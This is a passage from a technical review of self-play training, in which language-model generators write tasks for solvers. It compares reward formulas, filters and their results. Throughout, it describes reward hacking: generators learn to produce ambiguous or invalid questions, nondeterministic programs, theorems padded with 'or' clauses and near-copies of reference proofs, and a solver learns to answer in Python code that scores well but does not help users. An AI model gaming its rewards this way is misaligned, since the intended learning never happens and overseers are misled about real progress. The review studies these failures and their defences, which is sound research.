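| E | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| F | 8 | 7 | 8 | 5 |

With model 1 alone, both prompts have a best-minus-worst gap of 6 and a best-minus-average gap of 3. No other formula could separate them, because both prompts have the same six scores. eva would be equally likely to rewrite either prompt. Training on the greetings would push the solver towards answer F and away from answer A for no good reason.

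A second reward model can distinguish the prompts. Model 1 picks the best and worst answers, F and A, and model 2 measures the gap between them. The gap is 7 − 3 = 4 on the vaccine prompt, so most of it remains, and 5 − 5 = 0 on the greeting. Scoring the answers again with model 1 would not help, because a reward model normally gives the same text the same score.

This check works only if the two models make different errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all of them share. If both models gave higher scores to longer greetings, the gap would look real. Detecting this bias would take outside evidence, such as rankings of the greetings by people who don't know the scores.

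eva's rewriting may make such errors more common. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that people disagree more about answers to complex or ambiguous prompts, so reward models have less reliable data to learn from there. Three rounds of eva raised the average complexity of its prompts from 2.9 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. A much larger reward model might be expected to help, but replacing the 8-billion-parameter one with one of 27 billion raised the Arena-Hard result only from 60.1% to 60.3%.

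### Paying for low scores

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* uses a reward model but does not estimate regret. Its generator is trained on a minimax reward, which is the negative of the solver's average score. This reward can favour nonsense, impossible requests, and prompts where the reward model gives every answer a low score.

The system has two guards against nonsense. The first is a penalty on both players for moving too far from the original model, which discourages the generator from producing meaningless strings of text. For the second, a frozen copy of the original model rates each prompt and answer together on seven yes-or-no criteria. Two of them ask whether the prompt contains an identifiable task and states it clearly, and the other five concern the answer. The solver receives this quality rating on top of its usual reward, and the generator's reward becomes

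average quality rating − average reward-model score

Without the quality rating, some runs eventually degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, which scored highly but did not help the user.

The main experiments used a more reliable reward model and measured how often the trained 3-billion-parameter model beat its original version on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. A model already trained on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions, won 40.9% of comparisons. Self-play without the quality rating lowered its win rate to 40.0%, while self-play with the rating raised it to 43.1%. When self-play started from the original model, the rating made little difference, with win rates of 40.1% without it and 40.6% with it.

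Neither guard rules out a clear request that nobody could fulfil. After 1,000 training iterations, the generator produced a prompt for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank for air. The solver's response included a warning that this might be impossible, followed by a design. The generator's combined reward is also highest when the frozen model rates an answer well and the reward model scores it badly. This disagreement can result from a real weakness in the solver or from an erratic reward model.

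### Scoring answers against criteria

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score with a list of specific yes-or-no criteria. The generator receives a Wikipedia passage, searches for related material and writes a task, such as a summary, a plan or an essay. A frozen copy of the starting model acts as judge and writes three to five criteria based on the source material. The solver gets only the task and a search tool, and its score is the share of criteria its answer meets.

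The generator's reward depends on g, the solver's average score over eight attempts:

0.5 × format score + gate × (1 − 2|g − 1/2|)

The gate is 1 if the judge finds that the task relates to the passage and names its subjects clearly enough to look them up, and 0 otherwise. The last factor is R-Zero's formula with the average score in place of the pass rate.

That substitution weakens the link between the difficulty reward and learning. A pass rate of one half means that some attempts succeeded and others failed, but an average score of one half can come from eight answers that all meet the same two of four criteria. The generator would then earn the full difficulty reward, although the identical criteria scores give GRPO nothing to learn from. Kwan and colleagues justify the formula by showing that the variance of the scores is at most g(1 − g), but in this example the variance is zero. eva's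 gap would also be zero on such a task.

SCOPE nevertheless improved all three models in the paper. The table shows their average scores on eight tests of open-ended tasks, alongside those from GRPO training on about 9,000 curated prompts.

| Model | Before training | SCOPE | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

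A separate model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded these tests, so the gains do not come only from fitting SCOPE's own judge. The models also improved by 8 to 14 points on short-answer factual questions, which were not part of their training.

Kwan and colleagues also tested parts of the system in experiments with Qwen3-8B. When they stopped training the generator after the first of three rounds, the final score was 40.5 instead of 43.1. The solver's average score on the generated tasks rose to 0.71, which means the tasks had become too easy. Without the gate, the generator increasingly produced generic tasks that did not use the passage but still produced middling scores, and the final score fell to 37.4. SCOPE also reduces the solver's reward for very long answers, because the judge tends to score them higher. Without that penalty, training collapsed and the final score was 32.8, well below the starting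 model's score.

Keeping the judge frozen probably helps too. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* that judging errors do far more damage over repeated rounds when a model judges itself than when the judge stays frozen.

The quality of SCOPE's criteria matters more than the grader's ability to apply them. Varying the grader's size from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the average result by only 0.7 points, but having a 4-billion-parameter model write the criteria lowered it by 2.8. For a task about a businessman's plan to build a sports arena, the 4-billion-parameter model's criteria covered key events, motivations, financial details and project goals, but named no specific fact. The 8-billion-parameter model's criteria required answers to mention the $125,000 purchase of a team in 2003. Almost any answer on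 the topic could meet the vaguer criteria, so they barely separate good answers from poor ones.

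## When faulty questions earn the reward

Pass rates can mislead a generator, as can scores from a reward model. A question's pass rate p measures its difficulty only if the question has a single right answer and the system has that answer on record. If the question is ambiguous or the recorded answer is wrong, the solver's attempts may split evenly between right and wrong for that reason, and a reward that peaks at p = 1/2 then scores the question as ideal practice.

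### Five questions and a majority vote

The table shows five invented questions, the reward R-Zero would give each, 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, and whether each would pass its filter, which keeps a question if three to seven of ten answers agree. The rewards leave out the repetition penalty.

| Question | Ten answers | Agreement p | Reward | Enters training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, solved half the time | 5 right, 5 different errors | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
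| Two equally natural readings | 5 for each reading | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Sound, with a tempting mistake | 6 share a wrong answer, 4 are right | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Meaningless, any number could be the answer | 10 different answers | 0.1 | 0.2 | No |
| Meaningless, with four options | 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four options | 0.4 | 0.8 | Yes |

An example of the second kind is "In how many ways can two dice show a total of 8?" The answer is 5 if the order of the dice matters and 3 if it doesn't. Ten answers won't always split exactly in half, but chance affects the first two questions equally, so each earns 0.75 on average and passes the filter 89% of the time.

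The ambiguous question resembles the T-shaped mazes described earlier, where regret is irreducible because the learner has no information about which way to turn. If the system recorded one reading at random as correct for each such question, the solver could only guess. Its pass rate on new ambiguous questions would stay at one half, and the generator could keep earning the full reward for them. In R-Zero, the label comes from a vote among the solver's own answers, so training pushes the solver towards whichever reading won. Its answers then agree more often, and the generator's reward falls. The solver has learned an arbitrary convention, and the generator needs another ambiguous question to keep earning the reward.

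The third question is good, and the solver's true pass rate on it is 0.4. R-Zero would also give a reward of 0.8 for that pass rate, so its estimate of the difficulty is fair. The harm comes from training the solver on the wrong label. If three of its five training answers match that label and the other two are correct, GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.82 and each correct one −1.22. This makes the solver more likely to repeat the error, and no change to the shape of the generator's reward would prevent that.

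Questions that the solver answers at random earn little when the answers can scatter widely, but they can earn a high reward when there are only a few options. With four options, such a question earns 0.80 on average, slightly more than the sound question in the first row, and passes the filter more than 99% of the time. R-Zero prompts for open-ended mathematics problems, so this case may be rare there. SPICE, which takes its answers from documents, does use four-option multiple-choice questions. Blind guessing gives a pass rate of 0.25 on these, and SPICE's formula assigns that rate a reward of 0.82.

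Other measures of disagreement have different weaknesses. *EvoLMM* (2025), a system that writes questions about images, measures difficulty by the entropy of the solver's answers, which is higher when the answers vary more. The paper notes that ambiguous or poorly grounded questions also have high entropy. By this measure, the meaningless question with ten different answers would count as the hardest of the five.

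In *RISE*, Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained models to write and answer questions about unlabelled images. Without controls on quality and variety, the generator drifted towards asking for estimates of quantities or physical values that cannot be determined from a single image. The solver's answers to such questions vary, so the generator can easily get agreement close to one half by asking them.

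### Label accuracy in R-Zero

Huang and colleagues measured how often R-Zero's pseudo-labels were right. After each of the first three rounds, they compared the pseudo-labels for 200 generated questions with GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as correct. They repeated the measurement with Gemini as the judge. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, whose average on the mathematics tests was 42.58 before training.

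| Round | Labels right (GPT-4o) | Solver's own answers right (GPT-4o) | Labels right (Gemini) | Average on mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 59% | 71% | 48.06 |
| 2 | 69% | 51.5% | 56% | 48.44 |
| 3 | 63% | 50.5% | 49% | 49.07 |
| 4 | | | 42% | 46.52 |

The two judges differ by up to 14 points, so the exact accuracy of the labels is uncertain, but both show it falling steeply. The labels were still more accurate than the solver's individual answers in every round, though their advantage shrank from 20 points in the first round to 12.5 in the third. This advantage may explain how training helped despite so many errors, since a majority is often right when a single attempt is not, and training towards the majority answer then improves the solver.

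Models of every size improved at first and then got worse. The average score peaked after the first round for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, after the second for the 1.7-billion model, and after the third for the 4-billion model. The link between size and peak round is not clear-cut, because the 1.7-billion model scored only 0.01 higher in its second round than in its first. The two smaller models first dropped clearly in the third round, by about two points, and the largest dropped in the fourth. All three still finished above their starting scores.

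Huang and colleagues suggest that models may decline because training only on their own output reduces their variety or amplifies their biases. They argue that inaccurate labels are not the main cause. In any given round, labels were about equally accurate for all three model sizes, as judged by Gemini. Yet the smallest model began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, while the largest was still at its best when only 49% were.

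The argument rules out a single accuracy threshold for every model, but larger models may tolerate more wrong labels. Label accuracy also fell in every run, so there is no run with accurate labels to compare against. The figures don't show why the labels got worse. The first-round solver's accuracy fell from 59% on the first set of questions to 47% on the third. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the questions became harder, but questions without a right answer would also lower the solver's score.

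### Repairing the questions

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 200 questions from each of five R-Zero rounds and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge whether each was valid. Invalid questions had faults such as an ambiguous definition, a missing condition or contradictory assumptions. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

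R-Zero's filter, intended partly as a quality check, increased the share of invalid questions. Only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed it were valid. These figures imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. The filter rejects questions whose answers scatter widely, but it also rejects sound questions that are easy for the solver and keeps faulty ones that split the solver's votes.

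To test whether these questions do harm, Li and colleagues built two training sets of 1,273 questions, 766 of which were valid and appeared in both. The first set also contained 507 invalid questions. The second contained versions of those 507 that GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired, keeping the topic and changing the difficulty as little as possible. They trained a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on each set. The model averaged 46.17 on seven mathematics tests before training. The two copies did about equally well at first and then diverged, finishing at 46.54 with the invalid questions and 49.91 with the repaired ones.

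This is better evidence about cause than the R-Zero measurements, because the two sets differed only in those 507 questions. Almost all the benefit of training disappeared when they were left faulty. But a much stronger model rewrote the questions and may have improved them in other ways. A third set with the invalid questions removed would have separated the harm from those questions from the benefit of their replacements.

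### Turning the data gate on and off

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked whether stability depends more on the rewards or on the data gate that filters the training tasks. They used Qwen3-4B-Base as both generator and solver in two tasks.

In the first task, the generator writes a Python function and an input, and the solver predicts the output. The second task has the same form but uses a toy language with 15 operators and two integer variables. For example, MAX(x, NEG(y)) gives 5 when x is 2 and y is −5. Every valid expression in this language has exactly one integer result. Python programs can be less predictable, and the model has seen a lot of Python, so the toy language removes two possible explanations for a collapse.

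The experiments varied three things:

- **The gate:** With the gate on, a Python program enters training only if it runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, anything in a readable format enters.
- **The solver's reward:** The solver makes 16 attempts at each task. It earns either 1 for each answer that matches the true output, or the share of the 16 answers that agree with the one it gave. Under the second rule, an answer that 12 attempts share earns 0.75, whether or not it is right.
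- **The generator's reward:** The generator always earns 1 − p, with p estimated from eight attempts. The reference answer is either the true output or the output that the generator itself claimed.

The table shows accuracy after training for the seven combinations that Pu and colleagues ran. Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the toy language.

| Gate | Reference for the generator's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Toy language |
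|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Generator's claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Generator's claim | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Generator's claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, every run with the gate succeeded and every run without it collapsed. Separate tests of predicting inputs and writing code showed the same split. The toy language results come from 150 test expressions, so gains of 7 to 10 points are only modest evidence of learning there, but the falls to 38% and 18% are too large to be chance.

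The solvers with an agreement reward collapsed because it is easier to give consistent answers than correct ones. Once all 16 attempts give the same answer, each earns 1 and every advantage is zero, so the solver gets no training signal to correct a wrong answer. In Python without the gate, the solver's average agreement exceeded its true accuracy by about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, which means it almost always agreed with itself and was almost always wrong.

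The solvers rewarded for matching the true output failed differently. The generator filled the training set with programs whose output depended on random ordering in Python, on how the computer displays decimals, or on side effects. The "true" output of such a program is partly accidental, so matching it teaches nothing. The toy language cannot produce such programs, and the same two solvers stayed close to their starting accuracy in that language.

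Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without one. With the gate on, the solver learned Python from agreement alone, reaching 67% compared with 71% for true outputs. But the gate checks each question by running the program, without revealing the answer to the solver, and a mathematics problem written in ordinary language has no equally simple test. The result therefore does not show that a system without outside checks can be stable.

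The conclusion about rewards is broader than its evidence, because all seven generators earned the minimax reward, 1 − p. That reward is highest for a program whose output nobody can predict, so it is the one most likely to favor faulty programs when the gate is removed. No run used learnability, R-Zero's formula or any other reward that peaks at p = 1/2. Such a reward would be zero for a program that no answer ever matches. It could still reach its maximum for a program that prints one of two outputs at random, so a gate would probably remain useful, but the study did not test this.

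### True answers that sped up the collapse

Surprisingly, among the Python runs that had no gate and rewarded the solver for agreeing with itself, the collapse came sooner when the generator's reward used true outputs than when it used the generator's own claims. Pu and colleagues suggest that access to the true outputs leads the generator to write clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver most easily agrees with itself.

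The only evidence for this finding is a comparison of two runs that both ended near zero, and the explanation has not been tested separately. In the toy language, the run with true outputs finished higher, at 38% compared with 18%. In Python, a run with the same pair of rewards reached 67% with the gate on, so true answers were harmful only when the training set was unfiltered and the solver earned reward for agreement.

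### How much a gate can leak

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also let in a fixed share of the Python programs that failed the check. They tested seven leak rates from 0% to 100%, rewarding the solver for agreeing with the generator's claims.

The problem appeared in training at a much lower leak rate than in tests. A leak rate of 5% widened the gap between agreement and accuracy on training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at a leak rate of 20%, but it dropped to 0.4% at 40%. This collapse did not show in a broader average over several kinds of test, which at 40% was 32.9%, still slightly above its starting value of 31.3%.

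The share of faulty tasks in the training set depends on both the leak rate and how many programs fail the check. With a leak rate of 40%, 29% of the admitted programs are faulty if half of all programs fail, and 62% if four in five fail. A generator that drifts towards faulty programs therefore also raises their share in training, which can reinforce the drift. Pu and colleagues contrast their results with a study of fixed question sets, where a checker with up to 15% wrong labels gave most of the benefit of a perfect one.

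A strict gate can also leave the solver short of new tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the generator's outputs entered the training set, and learning stalled once the solver had exhausted the stored tasks. Loosening the gate did not help. In one run, where the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%, accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for a gate that stayed strict throughout. Oddly, a 5% leak from the beginning did much less damage, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

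### Comparing the two leading answers

Of the ways to handle ambiguous questions, reusing the votes the system already has takes the least computation. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding et al., 2026) describes DiagEvo, which rewards its generator with R-Zero's formula but adds a condition to the filter. A question enters training only if its most common answer has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the second most common.

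Splits of 5–5 and 6–4 both fail this test, while a question with five right answers and five different errors passes. DiagEvo collects 12 answers per question, so a question with two equally likely answers passes by chance at most 39% of the time, compared with 89% under R-Zero's rule. The test can't detect a common mistake when the remaining answers are scattered.

Adding the condition raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics tests from 70.9% to 72.3%. The gain is larger than the variation between runs of the full system on any of those tests. To check the labels, Wei and colleagues had people verify and correct the reference answers to 200 generated questions. For a solver trained without DiagEvo's additions, label accuracy fell from 83% after the first round to 65% after the fifth. With DiagEvo's memory of the solver's past mistakes guiding the generator, fifth-round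 accuracy was 72%. Adding the new condition raised it to 75%, a difference of only six questions.

### Answers from outside the loop

A computer can check some mathematical answers automatically, such as an indefinite integral, which it can test by differentiating. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that solvers trained on verified integrals beat R-Zero's best round by 12 to 20 percentage points on three sets of integrals. R-Zero did worse on these sets than ordinary GRPO training. The verified system and R-Zero differ in more than the verifier, so not all of the 12 to 20 points are due to checking.

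Most mathematics questions have no such test. For general mathematics, the same paper uses a less strict verifier, which Li and colleagues identify as GPT-5.4. The solver beat R-Zero on every benchmark except GSM8K. The standard for a good question then comes from a stronger model, which a laboratory would not have when training its own strongest model.

Answers can also come from documents, as in SPICE. When Liu and colleagues removed the document collection, the overall average fell from 43.9% to 40.7%. Removing it changed the topics of the questions as well as the source of the answers, so the drop doesn't measure how much accurate answers contributed. SPICE also gives the generator a reward of −0.1 for an invalid question, but it checks only the format, so an ambiguous question in the right format avoids the penalty.

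### Paying for validity

The generator's reward can also include a judgment of the question. In *RISE*, the solver doubles as a supervisor that decides whether a question is well formed, answerable from the image and of the type the generator declared. The generator earns

min(c, 1 − c) + 0.2v + 0.2b

where c is the agreement among the solver's ten answers, v is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, and b is a bonus for types of question that have recently been rare.

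This favours valid questions over invalid ones of similar difficulty, but an invalid question can still earn more. With no bonus, an invalid question with agreement of 0.5 earns 0.5, while a valid one with agreement of 0.8 earns 0.4. The supervisor therefore also filters the training data, keeping a question only if it accepts both the question and the majority answer.

Xu and colleagues compared training with and without the supervisor, leaving out the bonus. After 20 steps, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 50.6 with the supervisor and 50.4 without it. After 60 steps, it averaged 51.7 with the supervisor and 44.9 without it, below its starting score of 48.2. By then, fewer than 10% of the questions generated without the supervisor were valid and correctly labeled. The comparison removed the supervisor from both the reward and the gate, so it doesn't show which of the two prevented the collapse.

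The supervisor mattered much less when training switched between generator and solver every 20 steps instead of every five. The final averages were then 50.8 with the supervisor and 50.0 without it. It also mattered much less for a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Without the supervisor, that model did not collapse, and about 30% of its questions remained valid with correct labels. Removing the supervisor from the full system lowered the average from 57.4 to 56.2.

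According to another model used as the judge, the supervisor caught about 90% of faulty questions and labels, but about 30% of what it rejected was sound. If half of 100 candidates were faulty, it would reject about 64 of them, including 19 sound ones, and only 14% of the remainder would be faulty. Losing some sound questions is reasonable because it is easy to generate more.

Li and colleagues went further with R-Quest, in which an invalid question can never earn more than a valid one. They first train the base model to reply "INVALID" to faulty questions, using examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol. During self-play, the solver then judges each new question nine times. If more than half of the replies are "INVALID", the generator earns 1/2 − u, where u is the share of such replies. This reward is negative however evenly the solver's answers would split. Otherwise, the generator earns the smaller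 of p and 1 − p, if the question also passes a novelty check. The same validity check filters the solver's training questions.

Over ten rounds, R-Zero's mathematics average peaked at 49.1 in the third and fell to 34.6 in the last, below the untrained model's 46.2. R-Quest scored above R-Zero's peak in every round and reached its own best result, 51.9, in the tenth. Without the validity feedback, R-Quest also collapsed late in training. Without the novelty check, it declined mildly but stayed above the untrained model.

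The share of valid questions in R-Quest rose from 88% in the first round to at least 94.5% from the fourth round onwards. Among valid questions in the tenth round, the majority answers used as labels were correct for 55% of R-Quest's questions, compared with 2% of R-Zero's.

R-Quest needs outside help to start, and GPT-5.6-Sol both supplied the examples of invalid questions and judged the results. The validity figures therefore partly measure how well the system learned that model's standards. By the tenth round, the solver rejected 86% of the invalid questions in a separate test set, but its overall accuracy there implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones.

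Freezing the judge lowered R-Quest's best mathematics average over five rounds from 51.6 to 49.9, whereas in the self-rewarding systems described earlier, a frozen judge was the safer choice. R-Quest's judge trains on the original labelled examples in every round, which may keep it from drifting.

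## When a half-solved question teaches little

A solver can succeed on half its attempts at a clear question with a correct recorded answer and still learn little from training on it. The pass rate measures how often the solver succeeds now, while learning progress measures how much training on the question improves the solver, both on that question and on others. Questions with the same pass rate can differ widely in learning progress.

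A solver that does each step of arithmetic correctly 99% of the time gets through a 69-step calculation without an error half the time, so the question earns the generator the full reward under R-Zero's formula. If training on such questions cuts the error rate per step from 1% to 0.9%, the pass rate on the long calculation rises from 50% to 54%, but on a three-step problem it rises only from 97.0% to 97.3%. The generator can then lengthen the calculation to 77 steps, which brings the pass rate back to one half, and earn the full reward again for the same kind of question.

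Joining easy questions together has a similar effect. If a solver answers each of three unrelated questions correctly 80% of the time, and a new question asks for the total of the three answers, the solver will get all three parts right, and therefore the total, about 51% of the time. R-Zero's formula gives 0.40 for each question alone and 0.98 for the combined question, even though it involves nothing new. The combined question may even be worse practice than the separate ones, because when the total is wrong, the solver has still answered an average of 1.8 of the three parts correctly, and GRPO makes the whole answer less likely, including those correct parts.

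Exact regret would not separate these questions from better ones either, since it is 1 − p on any solvable pass-or-fail task.

### Theorems joined by "or"

The clearest documented case comes from theorem proving. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator and a solver on theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so what went wrong cannot be explained by incorrect proofs being accepted. The goal was to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible, and both models started as copies of a 7-billion-parameter prover.

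For each target that the solver has not yet proved, the generator writes a related but easier theorem, and the solver attempts it eight times. The difficulty reward is 1 − p, where p is the pass rate, but it is zero if every attempt fails or if p is among the highest 30% in the batch. In the full system, a third copy of the model, called the Guide, scores how relevant the new theorem is to its target and how cleanly it is stated. The generator's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by the Guide's score.

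Without the Guide, the generator increasingly wrote theorems with long conclusions, made of many statements joined by "or". Eventually over 80% of its theorems had such conclusions, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and its average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. Such a conclusion is true if any one of its statements is true, so adding statements may be an easy way to make a theorem harder to handle while keeping it provable. Pu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that generators learn to write degenerate tasks.

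The solver proved fewer of the targets at every point in training when the generator ran without the Guide, even though this generator supplied far more solvable theorems than the full system did and so did well by the pass-rate measure. According to curves fitted to the results, the solver would eventually prove 65.5% of the targets without the Guide and 67.1% with it. Bailey and colleagues treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, and this gap of 1.6 points is only slightly larger.

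Hiding the unproved targets from the generator as well had a much larger effect. The generator still wrote many theorems of suitable difficulty, but the solver did no better than one trained on the targets alone. Showing the generator the targets therefore mattered more than the Guide. The pass-rate reward also helped when the generator saw the targets, since a generator trained on the pass rate alone did better than an untrained one.

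The collapse began only after about 4 million model outputs, so it could easily go unnoticed in shorter experiments. Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's instructions after reading theorems generated in a long trial run and noting their faults, and a Guide for another subject might need the same manual work.

Repetition can be harder to see in questions written in ordinary language. *R-Diverse*, a 2026 paper on systems like R-Zero, found that questions which looked different often required nearly identical reasoning. Old patterns also returned in later rounds, because a penalty that compares questions only within a batch misses repeats from earlier rounds. *OpenSIR* (2025) also found that a generator with no reward for variety wrote repetitive problems of limited value to the solver.

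### Paying for measured improvement

A more direct reward would train the solver on the new questions and measure how much it improves on other problems. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, built a system called SOAR that does this. They collected competition mathematics problems that a 3-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 128 attempts. Half of these served to reward the generator and the other half to test the result. The generator and solver begin as copies of the same model, and the generator never sees the hard problems. Each round works as follows:

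1. The generator writes 256 questions with answers, which the program divides into four sets of 64.
2. For each set, four copies of the solver train on it separately for 10 steps.
3. Each copy attempts 64 of the hard problems, and the program subtracts the original solver's accuracy on the same problems.
4. The average gain of the four copies becomes the reward for every question in their set, and the generator trains on these rewards.
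5. The program discards the copies unless the average gain over the last three rounds exceeds one percentage point. In that case, a copy trained on the best set becomes the new solver.

Under this scheme, a 69-step calculation gets no reward unless practising it helps with the hard problems. But the signal is coarse, because one extra correct answer out of 64 changes a copy's gain by 1.6 percentage points, and a useless question gets the same reward as the useful ones in its set. *GASP* (2026) adds that the reward can be sparse or noisy when the target problems are extremely hard.

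The method also takes a lot of compute. Each round needs 16 short training runs, so the maximum of 200 rounds needs 3,200. A full run used 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, even though the model is small by current standards.

### Measured improvement against a pass-rate reward

Sundaram and colleagues also trained generators on the same pass-rate formula as Absolute Zero. They then trained new solvers on the hard training problems together with 128 questions from each trained generator. The table shows the share of hard test problems that these solvers answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts. HARP is a second collection of competition problems.

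| Training questions | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| With questions from pass-rate generators | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| With questions from improvement generators | 19.1% | 11.2% |
| With 128 questions from the MATH training set | 21.8% | 11.9% |

Generators rewarded for measured improvement did better on average than those rewarded for pass rate, but the pass-rate results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points on MATH. Much of the difference comes from reliability, since one of the three pass-rate generators produced questions that led to little or no progress, while the four improvement generators gave similar results. On OlympiadBench, which neither reward had used, the improvement generators trained for MATH did no better than the pass-rate generators, and those trained for HARP did about two points better.

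The pass-rate generators also wrote less varied questions. By one estimate, a set of 128 of their questions contained 11 distinct kinds, compared with 32 to 35 for the improvement generators and 35 for the untrained model.

However, this comparison puts pass rates at a disadvantage. A pass rate can score each question separately, but Sundaram and colleagues gave every question in a set the set's average reward to match SOAR. They also don't describe a penalty for repetition, and R-Zero lost half of its gain in mathematics without one.

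Another model judged that only 33% of the questions from SOAR's most successful sets had a fully correct answer, compared with 55% for the pass-rate generators. This is surprising because wrong labels did damage in other systems. Correct answers may matter less when the solver starts out failing every target problem and trains only briefly on the new questions.

### Estimating improvement without extra training

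*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces SOAR's training runs with a calculation. For any question with a known solution, a program can compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that solution more likely. CompassPlay computes one gradient for the generated question, g, and another for a set of reference problems, g_ref. A small training step of size η on the question should improve the model on the reference problems by about

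η × (g · g_ref)

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The generator's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Dividing out their lengths prevents a question from scoring well merely because its gradient is large.

The first test used Absolute Zero's programming tasks, with 32 problems from MATH as the reference. Over three runs, CompassPlay's solver averaged 58.4% on coding tests and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% for Absolute Zero's pass-rate reward. The mathematics result varied by about three points between runs, and CompassPlay used a third more compute. When both methods had about 69 GPU-hours, its lead shrank to 1.0 points in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

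The paper also includes a reimplementation of SOAR, which used more computing than either method and finished below the untrained model on both kinds of test. But this was a single run of 20 rounds, a tenth of the original maximum, and it departed from the original recipe in five ways, so it is better evidence of how much computing SOAR needs than of how well it works.

A second test showed that a generator can also exploit an improvement score. The test used the target theorems of Bailey and colleagues, and the reference was the proof of a theorem that the solver had already proved. The generator could see that theorem, and by the 75th iteration 96% of its eligible theorems were near-copies, many identical except for the names. With a pass-rate reward, copies had fallen below 1% by the 40th iteration. Multiplying the cosine by a measure of novelty stopped the copying. With this change, the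 solver proved as many targets in 93 iterations as it did in 150 with the pass-rate reward. By the 150th iteration, though, the totals were close, at 2,031 with the novelty measure and 2,010 with the pass-rate reward, and each version was run once.

SOAR avoids this shortcut by hiding the hard problems from its generator. This may make the generator less effective, since Bailey and colleagues' generator worked better when it was shown the target problems.

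### Actor-Curator

Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR-CURATOR*, apply an improvement score to choosing problems from an existing collection. A small language model, the curator, gives each problem a weight. At each step it picks 256 problems from 2,048 random candidates, and the solver makes eight attempts at each one and trains on them. The program then estimates how much the update improved the solver on each problem by averaging, over the eight attempts,

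(new probability of the attempt / old probability) × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose four attempts are right and four are wrong, and the update makes each right attempt 10% more likely and each wrong one 10% less likely. The right attempts contribute 1.1 × 0.5 each and the wrong ones 0.9 × (−0.5), so the average is 0.05, which matches a rise in the pass rate from 50% to 55%. The curator learns to give more weight to problems with larger estimated gains, without needing extra attempts. The whole method added 9% to 19% to training time.

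The table compares it with random choice and with PCL, a method that picks problems with a predicted pass rate near 50%. The solver had 3 billion parameters, and each figure is its best test score at any check during the first 100 steps.

| Test | Random choice | Pass rate near 50% | Actor-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 44.7% | 57.2% | 62.1% |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 35.1% | 34.1% | 37.6% |
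| ARC-1D (pattern puzzles) | 26.7% | 26.4% | 36.4% |
| MATH500 | 83.0% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 30.0% |

Actor-Curator beat the pass-rate method on all five tests, most clearly on ARC-1D. On AIME its lead is two problems out of 30, and on MATH500 random choice did best. Taking the best score from several checks also inflates every method's results somewhat.

The score measures improvement on the problem itself but, like the derivation of learnability by Tzannetos and colleagues, leaves out any effect on other problems. The 69-step calculation would get full credit for its rise from 50% to 54%, even though shorter problems barely benefit. The estimate also reuses the attempts the solver has just trained on, so memorising those answers would count as progress.

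### Aiming a question at an ability level

All of these rewards assume that a generator can learn to control difficulty. *ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models control it. In each session, a model must write a mathematics question that exactly one of two other models answers correctly. It first tries four questions on both solvers and sees a summary of their responses, then writes the final question. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers the final question three times, and the session counts only if all three answers agree.

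The benchmark uses 20 solvers, most with between 1.5 and 27 billion parameters. Each question writer is tested ten times on each of the 190 possible pairs of solvers, for 1,900 sessions. The best of five question writers succeeded in 44.9% of its sessions. As a question writer, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with one small and one large solver, whose abilities differ widely, and worst with two large ones.

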